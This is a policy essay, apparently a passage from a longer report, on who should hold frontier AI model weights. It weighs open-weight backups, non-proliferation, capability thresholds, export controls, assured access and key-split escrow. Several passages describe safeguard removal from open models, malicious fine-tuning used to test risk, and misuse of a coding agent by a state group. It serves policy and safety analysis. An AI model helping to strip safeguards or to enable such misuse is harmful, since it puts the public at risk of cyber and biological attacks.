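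Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because free models compete with the ones it sells. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of whether open weights are safe. By early August the White House had left open models out of its new AI framework but still had to decide what to do about Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

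### The argument from concentrated power

Even a reliable closed model leaves its users dependent on the company that controls access to it. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting advanced models for security gives this control to a few companies and US agencies. The think tank published it on 29 June, while Fable was still offline.

One of its examples comes from Fable's release. Anthropic had set the model up to hand risky requests to a weaker one and tell the user. It made an exception for requests that looked like distillation, which went to the weaker model without notice. Researchers protested, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. A user who runs a stored copy doesn't face this problem, because nobody else can swap the model.

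Stimson is also suspicious of the government. Officials can use export controls and pre-release reviews to reduce risk or to punish a company that has displeased them. Because the June order came soon after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, it was hard for outsiders to tell which purpose it served.

Stimson instead proposes supporting open models and spending more on defence, especially on patching software faster. It cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to nine months, and concludes that an open model with Mythos's abilities will exist within a year whatever the government does. However, "resilience" in this argument means software that can withstand an attack, which a country can improve without holding any weights. Stimson also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, so its argument is compatible with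 a delay before the most dangerous capabilities become public.

Brookings warns that a few dominant closed-model companies could influence regulators and keep new competitors out. Amodei has responded to this general worry by saying that open models solve only part of the problem, because people still need computing power to train and run them (Fortune, 2026). This is also a fair point against local copies. A ministry that stores Kimi K3 still depends on foreign chips to run it, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that national data centres mostly move a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. But installed chips normally keep working after an export ban, so the ministry would have time to adjust.

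Holding the weights can also give a customer bargaining power. An older CSIS paper, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, points out that military AI needs retuning as conditions change. Several contractors can compete for that work if the Pentagon has the weights; otherwise it must go back to the original developer. The US Army had the same concern about hardware when it rejected a cheaper bid for a new assault aircraft in favor of one that offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary.

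### The argument in seven premises

These arguments overlap, and few of their supporters would accept all of them in full. The rough outline below gives the version most directly relevant to backups. Its conclusion depends largely on three empirical premises, which are marked "to be tested".

1. A user of a hosted closed model can lose it suddenly, through a government order, a refusal or a business failure.
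2. For some users the loss would be serious, especially if attackers kept comparable tools.
3. No contract or treaty can remove this danger, because a supplier has to obey its own government.
4. A user with the weights and suitable computers can keep running the model whatever the supplier does.
5. The fallback works: the stored model is good enough for the tasks that must continue. **(To be tested)**
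6. The weights circulate anyway, so the user's copy adds little or nothing to their spread. **(To be tested)**
7. The hazard is tolerable: any harm from spreading the weights is smaller than the harm from being without a backup. **(To be tested)**

Therefore, governments and firms that depend on AI should store the weights of a capable model and keep the computers to run it.

The June shutdown showed that access can be lost suddenly. Supporters of guaranteed access would dispute the claim about contracts and treaties, because a government can bind itself by treaty in ways a company cannot.

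Woodward and Rogoyski claim only that a fallback model that trails the newest ones is "a floor, not parity". It can review code and sort logs, but it may miss flaws that an attacker's newer model finds. An old fallback would stay useful for longer if progress in AI slowed, but they think it would be unwise to plan on that. They also want countries to keep up with patching and password security, because the AI-assisted attacks seen so far have mostly exploited basic weaknesses.

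The claim that weights circulate anyway is strongest for a ministry that downloads a model already on the internet. It is weaker for the policy that Nvidia and its co-signatories want, which would encourage new American open models. Even the ministry's case weakens with time, because its stored model will fall behind and it will need somebody to publish a better one. If ministries and banks then pay for new releases, they can no longer say that the weights would have circulated without them.

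Woodward and Rogoyski also accept that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its origins may raise questions. Kostanyan would judge a release by its marginal risk, much as NTIA does. That test is hardest to pass for a new open model meant for cyber defence, since attackers could use it too.

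## The case for limiting who holds dangerous weights

Supporters of non-proliferation want to limit who holds the weights of models that could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Most of them do not object to other open-weight models. Dario Amodei, in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". AISI lists private hosting and a base that the provider cannot change or discontinue among the real benefits of open weights, and buyers of backup AI want both. The dispute is about cases where the best backup model is also dangerous.

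### Mistakes that nobody can correct

AISI describes open release of a model with dangerous capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible risk". The developer of a closed model can recover from a mistake. When a Chinese state-sponsored group misused Anthropic's coding agent in 2025, Anthropic could investigate and close the accounts because the requests passed through its systems. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer could have seen the requests or cut off the group's access.

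Developers cannot take back a dangerous model once they have published it, so waiting has value while the evidence is uncertain. They can still publish later if the model proves harmless. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of being seriously dangerous, and a year of testing would settle the question. Waiting gives up a year of the benefits of public use but avoids a one-in-ten chance of the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm would exceed roughly ten years of benefits. This assumes that the tests are good and that nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

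Having more developers also makes a release more likely, because a single reckless or mistaken developer can publish dangerous weights. If ten developers had models with the same hazard, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging its model safe to publish, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent.

Developers judge similar models differently. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged that its closed model, Claude Opus 4, might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, updated the same month, scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks are a poor guide to weapons risk, so DeepSeek may have been right to release it, but there was no common standard for judging that.

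Supporters also argue that a leak is harder to reverse than an outage. Foreign companies that lost access to Fable in June regained it after nineteen days. If someone had posted the weights of Mythos online during that time, no government order could have retrieved them. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because an outage during an attack on a hospital can do permanent harm, and the harm from a leak can fade as defenders fix the flaws that the model finds, even though copies remain. Stopping downloads can still slow the spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, and a safer replacement can make the dangerous model obsolete sooner.

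Biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Software companies can sometimes patch a flaw in days, but defenders against a pandemic would need years to respond even in the best case, as with the American programme for Covid vaccines.

For cyber risks, restricting weights may mainly delay attackers' access, but that delay could still prevent a good deal of harm. AISI treats the months between a closed model and a comparable open one as time for defenders to fix their systems using the closed model, before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

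### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for keeping dangerous AI in few hands. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and expect its approach to upset relations between the great powers. Their plan combines deterrence between those powers, economic and military competitiveness, and non-proliferation.

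Hendrycks and colleagues treat states and "rogue actors", such as terrorists, differently. The threat of retaliation may restrain a government, which has territory and a population to lose. A terrorist group may not care about retaliation, so others have to keep the weapon away from it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that "capable AI hackers and virologists" would let such groups do damage that now takes rare expertise. They compare keeping these capabilities from terrorists to keeping fissile material and biological agents from them, an aim rival states can share.

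They propose three kinds of protection:

- **Compute security:** governments keep track of advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from diverting them.
- **Information security:** developers protect their weights and sensitive research from thieves and spies.
- **AI security:** developers build safeguards that make a model refuse or resist dangerous uses.

The need for chips, the secrecy of the weights, and the safeguards back each other up. A thief who steals weights still needs chips to run them, and a criminal who opens an ordinary account still faces the safeguards. Publishing the weights removes the secrecy entirely and much of the protection from safeguards, which leaves the need for chips. That may still stop an amateur from running a model as large as Kimi K3, but it won't stop anyone from running a small model on a desktop computer.

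The nuclear comparison has an obvious weakness, because a second bomb takes more uranium, while a file can be copied almost for free. Easy copying makes weights harder to contain and the first leak more serious.

The plan's logic rules out publishing dangerous weights, but not every local backup, because an allied government with a well-guarded copy is not a rogue actor. That logic makes a private copy acceptable only if the holder can prevent theft, so a ministry that wants a frontier model on its own premises would have to show that it can protect the weights about as well as the developer does.

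### What OpenAI and Anthropic told Washington

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models in July 2026, while officials were considering how to respond to Kimi K3. Accounts of what the companies asked for differ. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national-security grounds. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). These accounts could all be true, because a company can ask for action against distillation or chip smuggling, which would hurt Chinese developers, without asking for a ban. Brockman was also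 speaking only about himself, not about OpenAI as a whole.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and get the strongest tools to cyber defenders. The company did not explain how the framework would work.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was much more hostile. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that he wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". According to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Ball also argued that open models inevitably hold back investment by the leading developers, and that the government should find a pretext for casting regulatory doubt on new models. He soon backed away from saying that regulatory action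 was the White House's best strategy and that open-weight models necessarily slow the development of technology. His worry about investment is separate from the argument about misuse, and more commercial.

Amodei's statement for Anthropic is the most detailed primary source. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. Open weights have little to do with this, because a developer might train the worst such model in secret and give it only to the Chinese army. His secondary fears are misuse by attackers and models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. On these, he thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed ones.

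Amodei opposes barring American businesses from using open models because it would address neither fear, since the people who carry out attacks are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Small models from startups and universities would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too.

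SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) reports that in June he had gone further and asked for governments to have the power to block models that independent auditors find dangerous. Anthropic's proposals could therefore stop the release of a particular model, though the company does not ask for a ban on open weights as a category. A ministry could keep using the copy of Kimi K3 it already had, but the next version might never come out.

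### Capability thresholds and tiered release

A capability threshold is a rule that applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Users can retrain an open model, so asking it dangerous questions is not an adequate test. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access so they can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure the worst result.

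OpenAI did something like this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. It delayed the release, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan and colleagues, calls the approach sensible but objects that OpenAI assessed its own model, and did so against a standard that changes as new models are released. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any single release failing the test. Other people soon published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed.

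In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access. Most models would stay open. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could apply to download it, much as they apply for sensitive medical records from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox without receiving its weights. The most dangerous models might stay closed to nearly everyone.

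Özcan and colleagues designed these tiers for research, and some would help buyers of backup AI more than others. A sandbox would not protect buyers from a cut-off, because its operator can close it. Verified downloads would give a ministry a working copy if governments extended the scheme to public bodies and the ministry met the security rules. That would be close to the kind of well-guarded copy that is compatible with non-proliferation.

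Developers can also try to remove a model's dangerous knowledge before publishing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute, with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that models trained on data filtered of harmful material could resist malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. A tax office does not need its model to know virology. Filtering probably helps less with cyber risks, because a model needs much the same skill to repair a software flaw as to exploit it.

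Sources disagree about where the burden of proof should lie. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only if there is credible evidence that its developer can mitigate the risks. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog essay more sympathetic to open weights, concedes that irreversibility is the best argument for restriction. Yet it argues for blocking a release only if there is extraordinary evidence that product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The irreversibility argument favours Özcan and colleagues' standard when the possible harm is very large. But applying that standard to every model could keep useful ones closed for years, because nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous use.

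### The short life of classification 4E091

In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first American export classification for model weights, 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The classification covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, over two and a half times what Meta had used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, then a leading open model. A company would have needed permission to send such weights abroad.

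The rule exempted published weights because the Commerce Department judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, on the reasoning that malicious actors would not bother to divert a model weaker than one they could download. More closed models would therefore have become exempt as open models improved.

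The rule would have required a developer to get a licence to install a closed frontier model in a foreign buyer's guarded government data centre as a backup. It would not have required a licence to publish equally capable weights for the whole world, even though that is a less safe way to give the buyer a local copy.

The rule was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

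There were legal as well as policy reasons to exempt published weights. American export rules generally do not cover published information, and a law that required permission to publish weights could conflict with constitutional free speech protections. During the disputes over encryption in the 1990s, some courts treated computer source code as speech. Weights are a harder case because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what another person thinks, whereas programmers do write and read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In other fields, such protections have included quick decisions and prompt court review.

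### What governments can control after publication

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, "but only at the right chokepoints." The weights are no longer one. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because running the largest models takes many of them, and training a successor takes far more. Cloud companies are another, since most users cannot run the largest models themselves.

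American officials have looked at several such measures. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence.

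The case for an outright ban looks much weaker. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a ban on open-weight models is feasible and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, calls enforcement nearly impossible once people can download the files.

Controls on hosts and customers would also mainly restrict people who obey the law. A bank would stop using its Chinese fallback model to avoid a penalty, but a criminal with a private copy would keep using it. Controls imposed after weights are published can therefore reduce supply resilience without reducing misuse much, which is a reason to focus on the decision to publish.

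| Tool | Where it applies | Effect on a buyer of backup AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Before publication | Weaker open models stay available; the strongest may not |
| Tiered release | At release | A vetted buyer may get a copy; others get a sandbox or a weaker model |
| Export licence for closed weights, as under 4E091 | Before a private copy goes abroad | A foreign buyer depends on the exporting government's permission |
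| Chip controls | Training and running models | A buyer in a restricted country may lack the hardware |
| Liability or bans for hosts | After publication | Lawful users may lose a hosted fallback |

### Whether the restrictions serve their sponsors

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they gain from scrutiny of free alternatives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls this a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warned that a ban on leading Chinese models could lock in the two companies' dominance.

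Companies that sell closed models have a commercial motive to favor limits, but that doesn't disprove their claim that releasing weights is irreversible. AISI, which has no model to sell, also says release is irreversible. Companies on the other side have interests too, and The State of AI notes this about chip sellers like Nvidia. Amodei responds, according to Fortune, that the choice between regulation that concentrates power and wide distribution of AI is a false one. Testing both open and closed models, with an exemption for weaker ones, would partly answer the objection.

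Even a common test would favour companies that sell closed models, because they could pass by pointing to their monitoring and filters, while an open developer would have to show that its model is safe after users have removed the safeguards. The difference in risk may justify the stricter requirement, but because closed-model companies would benefit from it, an independent tester would be more credible than one they had chosen.

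A government that can block dangerous models can also abuse that power. Alan Rozenshtein, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), argues that the June shutdown exposed enormous government power over frontier AI with no coherent legal standard for using it. Supporters of restrictions can reply that this calls for a better law, with published thresholds, deadlines and appeals to a court. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, the biosecurity writer Sophie makes most of the proposed American measures conditional on the government finding an unacceptable risk, perhaps after standardised tests.

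Such a law would protect American developers better than foreign customers. A French hospital has no vote in American elections, and withholding a model leaves it just as dependent, however carefully the decision is made. Non-proliferation therefore needs a separate way to keep legitimate users supplied. Otherwise, they bear the risk of a cut-off for everyone else's safety.

### If rivals publish anyway

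Restraint by one country may achieve little if developers in another release comparable models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) draws this lesson from the June order, arguing that it was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. American thresholds would also miss many of the relevant models. Sophie observes that the best open models are Chinese and that even Meta recently kept its most capable model closed.

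China's future policy is less certain than its record suggests. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called in a July 2026 speech both for open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If the Chinese government feared attacks on its own networks, it would have reasons to restrict the most dangerous releases. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China distributes open weights to make other countries dependent on it, which would be a reason to continue.

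Fear of Chinese dominance can also lead American policymakers to want more open models. The committee found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative, and its report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". If that means publishing stronger American weights, reducing dependence on China would spread capabilities that a policy against misuse would restrict.

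The benefit of withholding a dangerous model's weights depends on how soon a rival will publish an equally dangerous model. If the rival is about to do so, withholding prevents little misuse and deprives buyers of a backup. If the rival is six months behind, withholding gives defenders up to six months to prepare. An article in Just Security questions whether export controls can decide who leads in AI but says they "may buy time". Extra time helps most where defenders can use it to patch software, and less against a biological threat that would take years to prepare for.

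## The case for guaranteed access without handing over weights

A hospital that relies on a hosted model needs the service to continue, and it has little use for the weights unless holding them is the only way to ensure that. Assured access is meant to give users a firm enough promise of continued service that the weights can stay with the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would leave weaker models open and withhold only the weights of the most capable ones, so developers would keep their usual controls over those models and users would depend on the promise of access.

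### What each side would give

Stanford FSI's memo describes a possible bargain in which the United States offers another country assured access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. The memo does not specify the commitments, which might include protecting accounts against theft or reporting misuse. They might also involve foreign policy. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with Washington.

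Under a more ambitious bargain, countries would give up their own frontier programmes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress, includes a draft treaty for a joint project to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted access over a network and a share of the profits. This would reduce proliferation through new developers, but a country that accepted would have nothing of its own to fall back on if the project broke the agreement.

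*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out two ways for a group of allies to share a model. Everyone could use one central service, or the group could transfer the model to a licensed body in each country, which would then sell access to local users. A central service adds no copies of the weights but leaves the power to cut off access in one place. Licensed bodies in ten partner countries would add ten copies, still far fewer than if every bank and ministry kept its own.

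Demand for such a promise is high. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026) argues that countries like India worry less about AI becoming too powerful than about a few rich countries capturing its benefits, and that they need assured access. But countries that see catastrophic risks as remote may care little about the safety conditions attached to that access. According to Stanford FSI, they more readily recognise the loss of informal jobs as a danger. A government that accepts a safety clause only to get access may put little effort into enforcing it.

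### Criteria, consultation and exemptions

Woodward and Rogoyski model their version on the security-of-supply agreements that countries already make for energy and defence. They want dependent states to negotiate it together where possible, and to attach it to the packages of chips, cloud services and models that producer states already sell abroad.

With published criteria, a customer would know in advance why it might lose access to a model. Suppose the government could restrict a model only if it gave attackers materially more help than models already available. Anthropic could then have responded to the June order by citing its tests, in which weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable. Without a published rule, nobody could say whether those tests mattered.

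Advance consultation is harder to arrange because a real emergency may require cutting off access immediately. If a model's safeguards have just failed, giving allies a week's notice would also give attackers another week to use it. One compromise would be to suspend general access at once and consult allies only about a short list of essential users.

An exemption for allies works only if both the government and the developer have prepared for it. A treaty exempting French hospitals would have kept them connected on the evening of the June order only if Anthropic had already verified their accounts and had a way to serve them separately.

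The proposed remedies are of more limited use. Compensation does not restore a service, though having to pay it may make a government or supplier hesitate to cut the service off. Woodward and Rogoyski also mention "fallback purchase rights" but do not explain them. Such a right might let a customer buy a licensed copy of the model if the service ended, in which case using the guarantee would mean transferring the weights.

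### Differential access for defenders

A narrower guarantee of access would cover only people who defend computer systems. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, calls this differential access. Developers and governments would decide who can use models with strong hacking skills, aiming to help defenders more than attackers. They might promote a modest tool to everyone, vet the users of a stronger one, and restrict the most dangerous to a handful of organisations.

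Two companies already do something like this. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives large technology firms, security vendors and the maintainers of critical software access to Mythos. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber admits a wider group and, according to Lawfare, gives qualifying defenders graduated access to a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate agreements that cover future models as well as current ones. A power company with such an agreement would get the next model when the developer released it. This is an advantage over a stored copy, which falls further behind every month.

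They also find several problems with the existing programmes. Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so many defenders could not afford to use it widely even if admitted. A hospital that learns of a flaw may be unable to shut down its systems to fix it. A model reserved for a few defenders also attracts thieves, who can try to steal it from the developer, its contractors or any of the partners. Keeping the weights in one place therefore solves only part of the security problem.

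Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt focus on American agencies and infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski would extend the idea to allies, whose cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders would keep access even when a government curtailed it for the public. There has been some movement in this direction. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that after the June controls ended, Anthropic and the administration continued Glasswing, which Anthropic had said would bring Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. However, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

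A list of trusted users can also be used to exclude others. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI responded to government pressure in late June by initially releasing GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Being on the list helps a foreign defender considerably, but it does not guarantee access while Washington can remove users at will.

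### How escrow would work

Escrow would give a customer something more than a promise, because a copy of the weights would already be waiting outside the developer's control. An arrangement for a frontier model might work like this:

1. **Deposit.** The developer encrypts the weights, along with the software needed to run them, and gives the encrypted files to a custodian in another country. The custodian cannot use them without the key.
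2. **Splitting the key.** The developer divides the key into shares and gives one to each of several holders. A set number of them must cooperate to recover it.
3. **Triggers.** A contract or treaty defines the events that permit release, such as the developer's bankruptcy or a fourteen-day interruption of service, and names someone to decide whether one has occurred.
4. **Test restorations.** From time to time the holders recover the key at a guarded site, load the model and compare its answers with those of the live service. They then erase the readable copy and start again with a new key.
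5. **Release.** After a trigger, the holders unlock the files for a licensed operator, which runs the model for the affected customers.

The tests are easy to neglect, but without them a developer could deposit a damaged file or an old model, and nobody would find out until an emergency. However, each test briefly creates a readable copy of the weights, so testing more often gives a thief more chances to steal them. Hardware-protected hosting may reduce that danger if the protection works.

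The usual way to split a key comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir. *Mission Impossible* (2021), a paper on securing master keys, explains the method. Treat the key as a number, *D*. To require three holders out of five, choose two other numbers at random, *a* and *b*, and form the curve

*q*(*x*) = *D* + *ax* + *bx*<sup>2</sup>.

The first holder gets *q*(1), the second *q*(2), and so on up to *q*(5). Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out the curve and find the key, which is its value at *x* = 0. Two holders can't find the key, because curves of this kind can pass through their two points and still take any value at *x* = 0.

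For example, if the key is 7 and the curve is 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*<sup>2</sup>, the five shares are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three holders can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

### Who could block or force a release

Suppose an American developer has deposited a model in Switzerland under a three-of-five rule. The holders are the developer, the US Commerce Department, the French government, the Japanese government and a Swiss foundation. The US government then orders the developer to stop serving foreigners, and both American holders refuse to help.

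France, Japan and the foundation can still unlock the model if all three agree, so Washington needs to sway only one of them to block access. It might press Japan, which relies on American military protection, or threaten the foundation's access to American banks. How easily Washington can block access depends heavily on how many shares Americans hold, as the table shows. The last column assumes that the American holders refuse and that each of the others has an independent 90 per cent chance of cooperating.

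| American shares out of five | Other holders Washington must win over to block release | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | None | 0% |

The assumption of independence is generous, since a single American threat could frighten several holders at once.

Any three holders can also force a release when no trigger has occurred, because unlocking the model requires only enough shares. France, Japan and the foundation could do so during an ordinary trade dispute. A developer worried about this might ask for a four-of-five rule, but then any two holders, such as the two American ones, could block a release. In general, if *k* of *n* holders must agree, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can prevent a release, so a higher threshold protects the developer but makes the customer's access less certain.

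The custodian could also block access, even without a share of the key, by refusing to hand over the encrypted files. Storing copies with several custodians solves this with little added risk, because the copies are useless until the holders of the key shares agree to decrypt them.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on identity records in China, finds similar weaknesses in splitting a key among institutions. Too few holders may come together when someone has a legitimate need for the key. And if the state appoints them all, their independence is "institutional, not mathematical". The same would be true of five escrow holders that all answered to one government, no matter how many of them had to agree.

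A released model would also start to become outdated immediately. The developer might be forbidden to supply fixes, and an order like the one in June, which covered transfers to any foreign person, would probably stop it from depositing a successor. Escrow is better suited to covering an interruption than to permanently replacing a supplier. The licensed operator would also still need enough chips to run the model.

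### The nearest existing arrangements

No government or developer appears to have tried escrow of this kind with a frontier model. The closest proposal is in Forethought's draft plan. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt its weights and divide them among nine founding countries, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. The United States would be one of the nine, so it could not unlock the model alone or stop six others from unlocking it.

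But Forethought proposes the split to prevent the United States from seizing the project, not to keep customers supplied. Each founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, which would help prevent a takeover but do little to prevent interruptions. Releasing the weights would require two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold at least 52 per cent, so it could lawfully veto a release even though six other countries could carry one out.

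Cloud companies have gone further with source code, the instructions that programmers write. In April 2025, Microsoft said it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required it to suspend its services. It also promised to fight in court any government's order to stop its European cloud operations. A year later, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reported that this promise was now in contracts with European governments and the European Commission, and that Microsoft had formed a continuity partnership with the German company Delos Cloud. It did not mention the copies in Switzerland.

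Amazon has made a similar arrangement for its European Sovereign Cloud. According to The Stack, authorised staff living in the EU will have independent access to a copy of its source code so that they can maintain the service even in an extreme emergency. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that German companies set up for the purpose run the cloud, and that it has no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU. But InfoQ (2026) quotes Sebastian Vogelsang, who asked what would stop Amazon or the US government from disabling the cloud remotely, and whether it relied on licences or updates that someone abroad could revoke.

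These examples show that large American companies will plan publicly for an order from their own government, but they are weaker evidence that an AI developer would deposit its weights. Code for a cloud service is of limited use to a thief without the data centres and the staff who run it. A thief could run stolen weights with only chips and fairly standard software, so a developer has more to lose from a leak.

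### Why the promise might fail

The most serious objection to assured access is that the government making the promise can also break it. A contract with the developer gives little protection, because the developer has to obey its government. Even Microsoft has committed only to contesting a cutoff order in court. The customer has no service while it waits for a court to rule, and the court may suspend the order quickly or refuse to, as Anthropic found when two courts reached opposite results in its dispute with the Pentagon.

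A treaty would be stronger because it would bind the government itself. But a president can withdraw from many treaties, and Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why such promises are hard to make believable. They study a higher-stakes case, in which the United States tries to convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but much of the reasoning also applies here. A government can make a promise harder to break, for example by making it in public so that breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, especially if the United States seemed to gain. Voters may care more about promises to allies, but probably not enough for an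 election to turn on whether foreign hospitals lost access to a chatbot.

The problem gets worse over time. The officials who made the promise leave, and their successors may have other aims. And if AI makes a country much richer and more powerful, a penalty that looked large when it signed the treaty may come to look trivial. An access treaty is most valuable when models are most important, which is also when the temptation to break it is greatest.

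Recent American policy has not helped make guarantees of access credible. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the administration scrapped the previous government's chip rule and relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress pushed to tighten them. It advises allies to be careful about "outsourcing security guarantees to an AI stack they do not control". Woodward and Rogoyski think credibility is an even bigger problem for AI than for satellite navigation, because the suppliers are private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

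Some countries may not be promised access at all. Stanford FSI thinks the bargain is most viable with states that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It is unclear what a small, poor country could offer.

### Leverage, custody abroad and the June exemptions

One reply is that a promise can hold without trust if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the Dutch company ASML, which dominates the machines used to make advanced chips, and to Taiwan's chip factories. Forethought lists threats that countries in the supply chain could make to win a share in an international project, including withholding those machines or closing their markets to American AI. These countries could make the same threats to defend an access agreement.

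Carrying out the threats would also hurt the country that made them, as the Netherlands would lose some of ASML's sales. The threats may also work only once. Stanford FSI calls leverage a depreciating asset because customers look for other suppliers after a country uses it. That is a reason to write the penalty into the agreement, where it can deter a cut-off, instead of improvising one afterwards. Ordinary commercial pressure was not enough in June, when the government issued its order even though American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

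Escrow outside the producer state answers the objection more directly. Once the weights and enough shares of the key are abroad, a new president can't undo the deposit. But Washington would first have to allow it, and a government that wants to keep its power to cut off customers has a strong reason to refuse. The international nuclear fuel bank faced a similar problem of trust, though encrypted weights and uranium need different kinds of protection.

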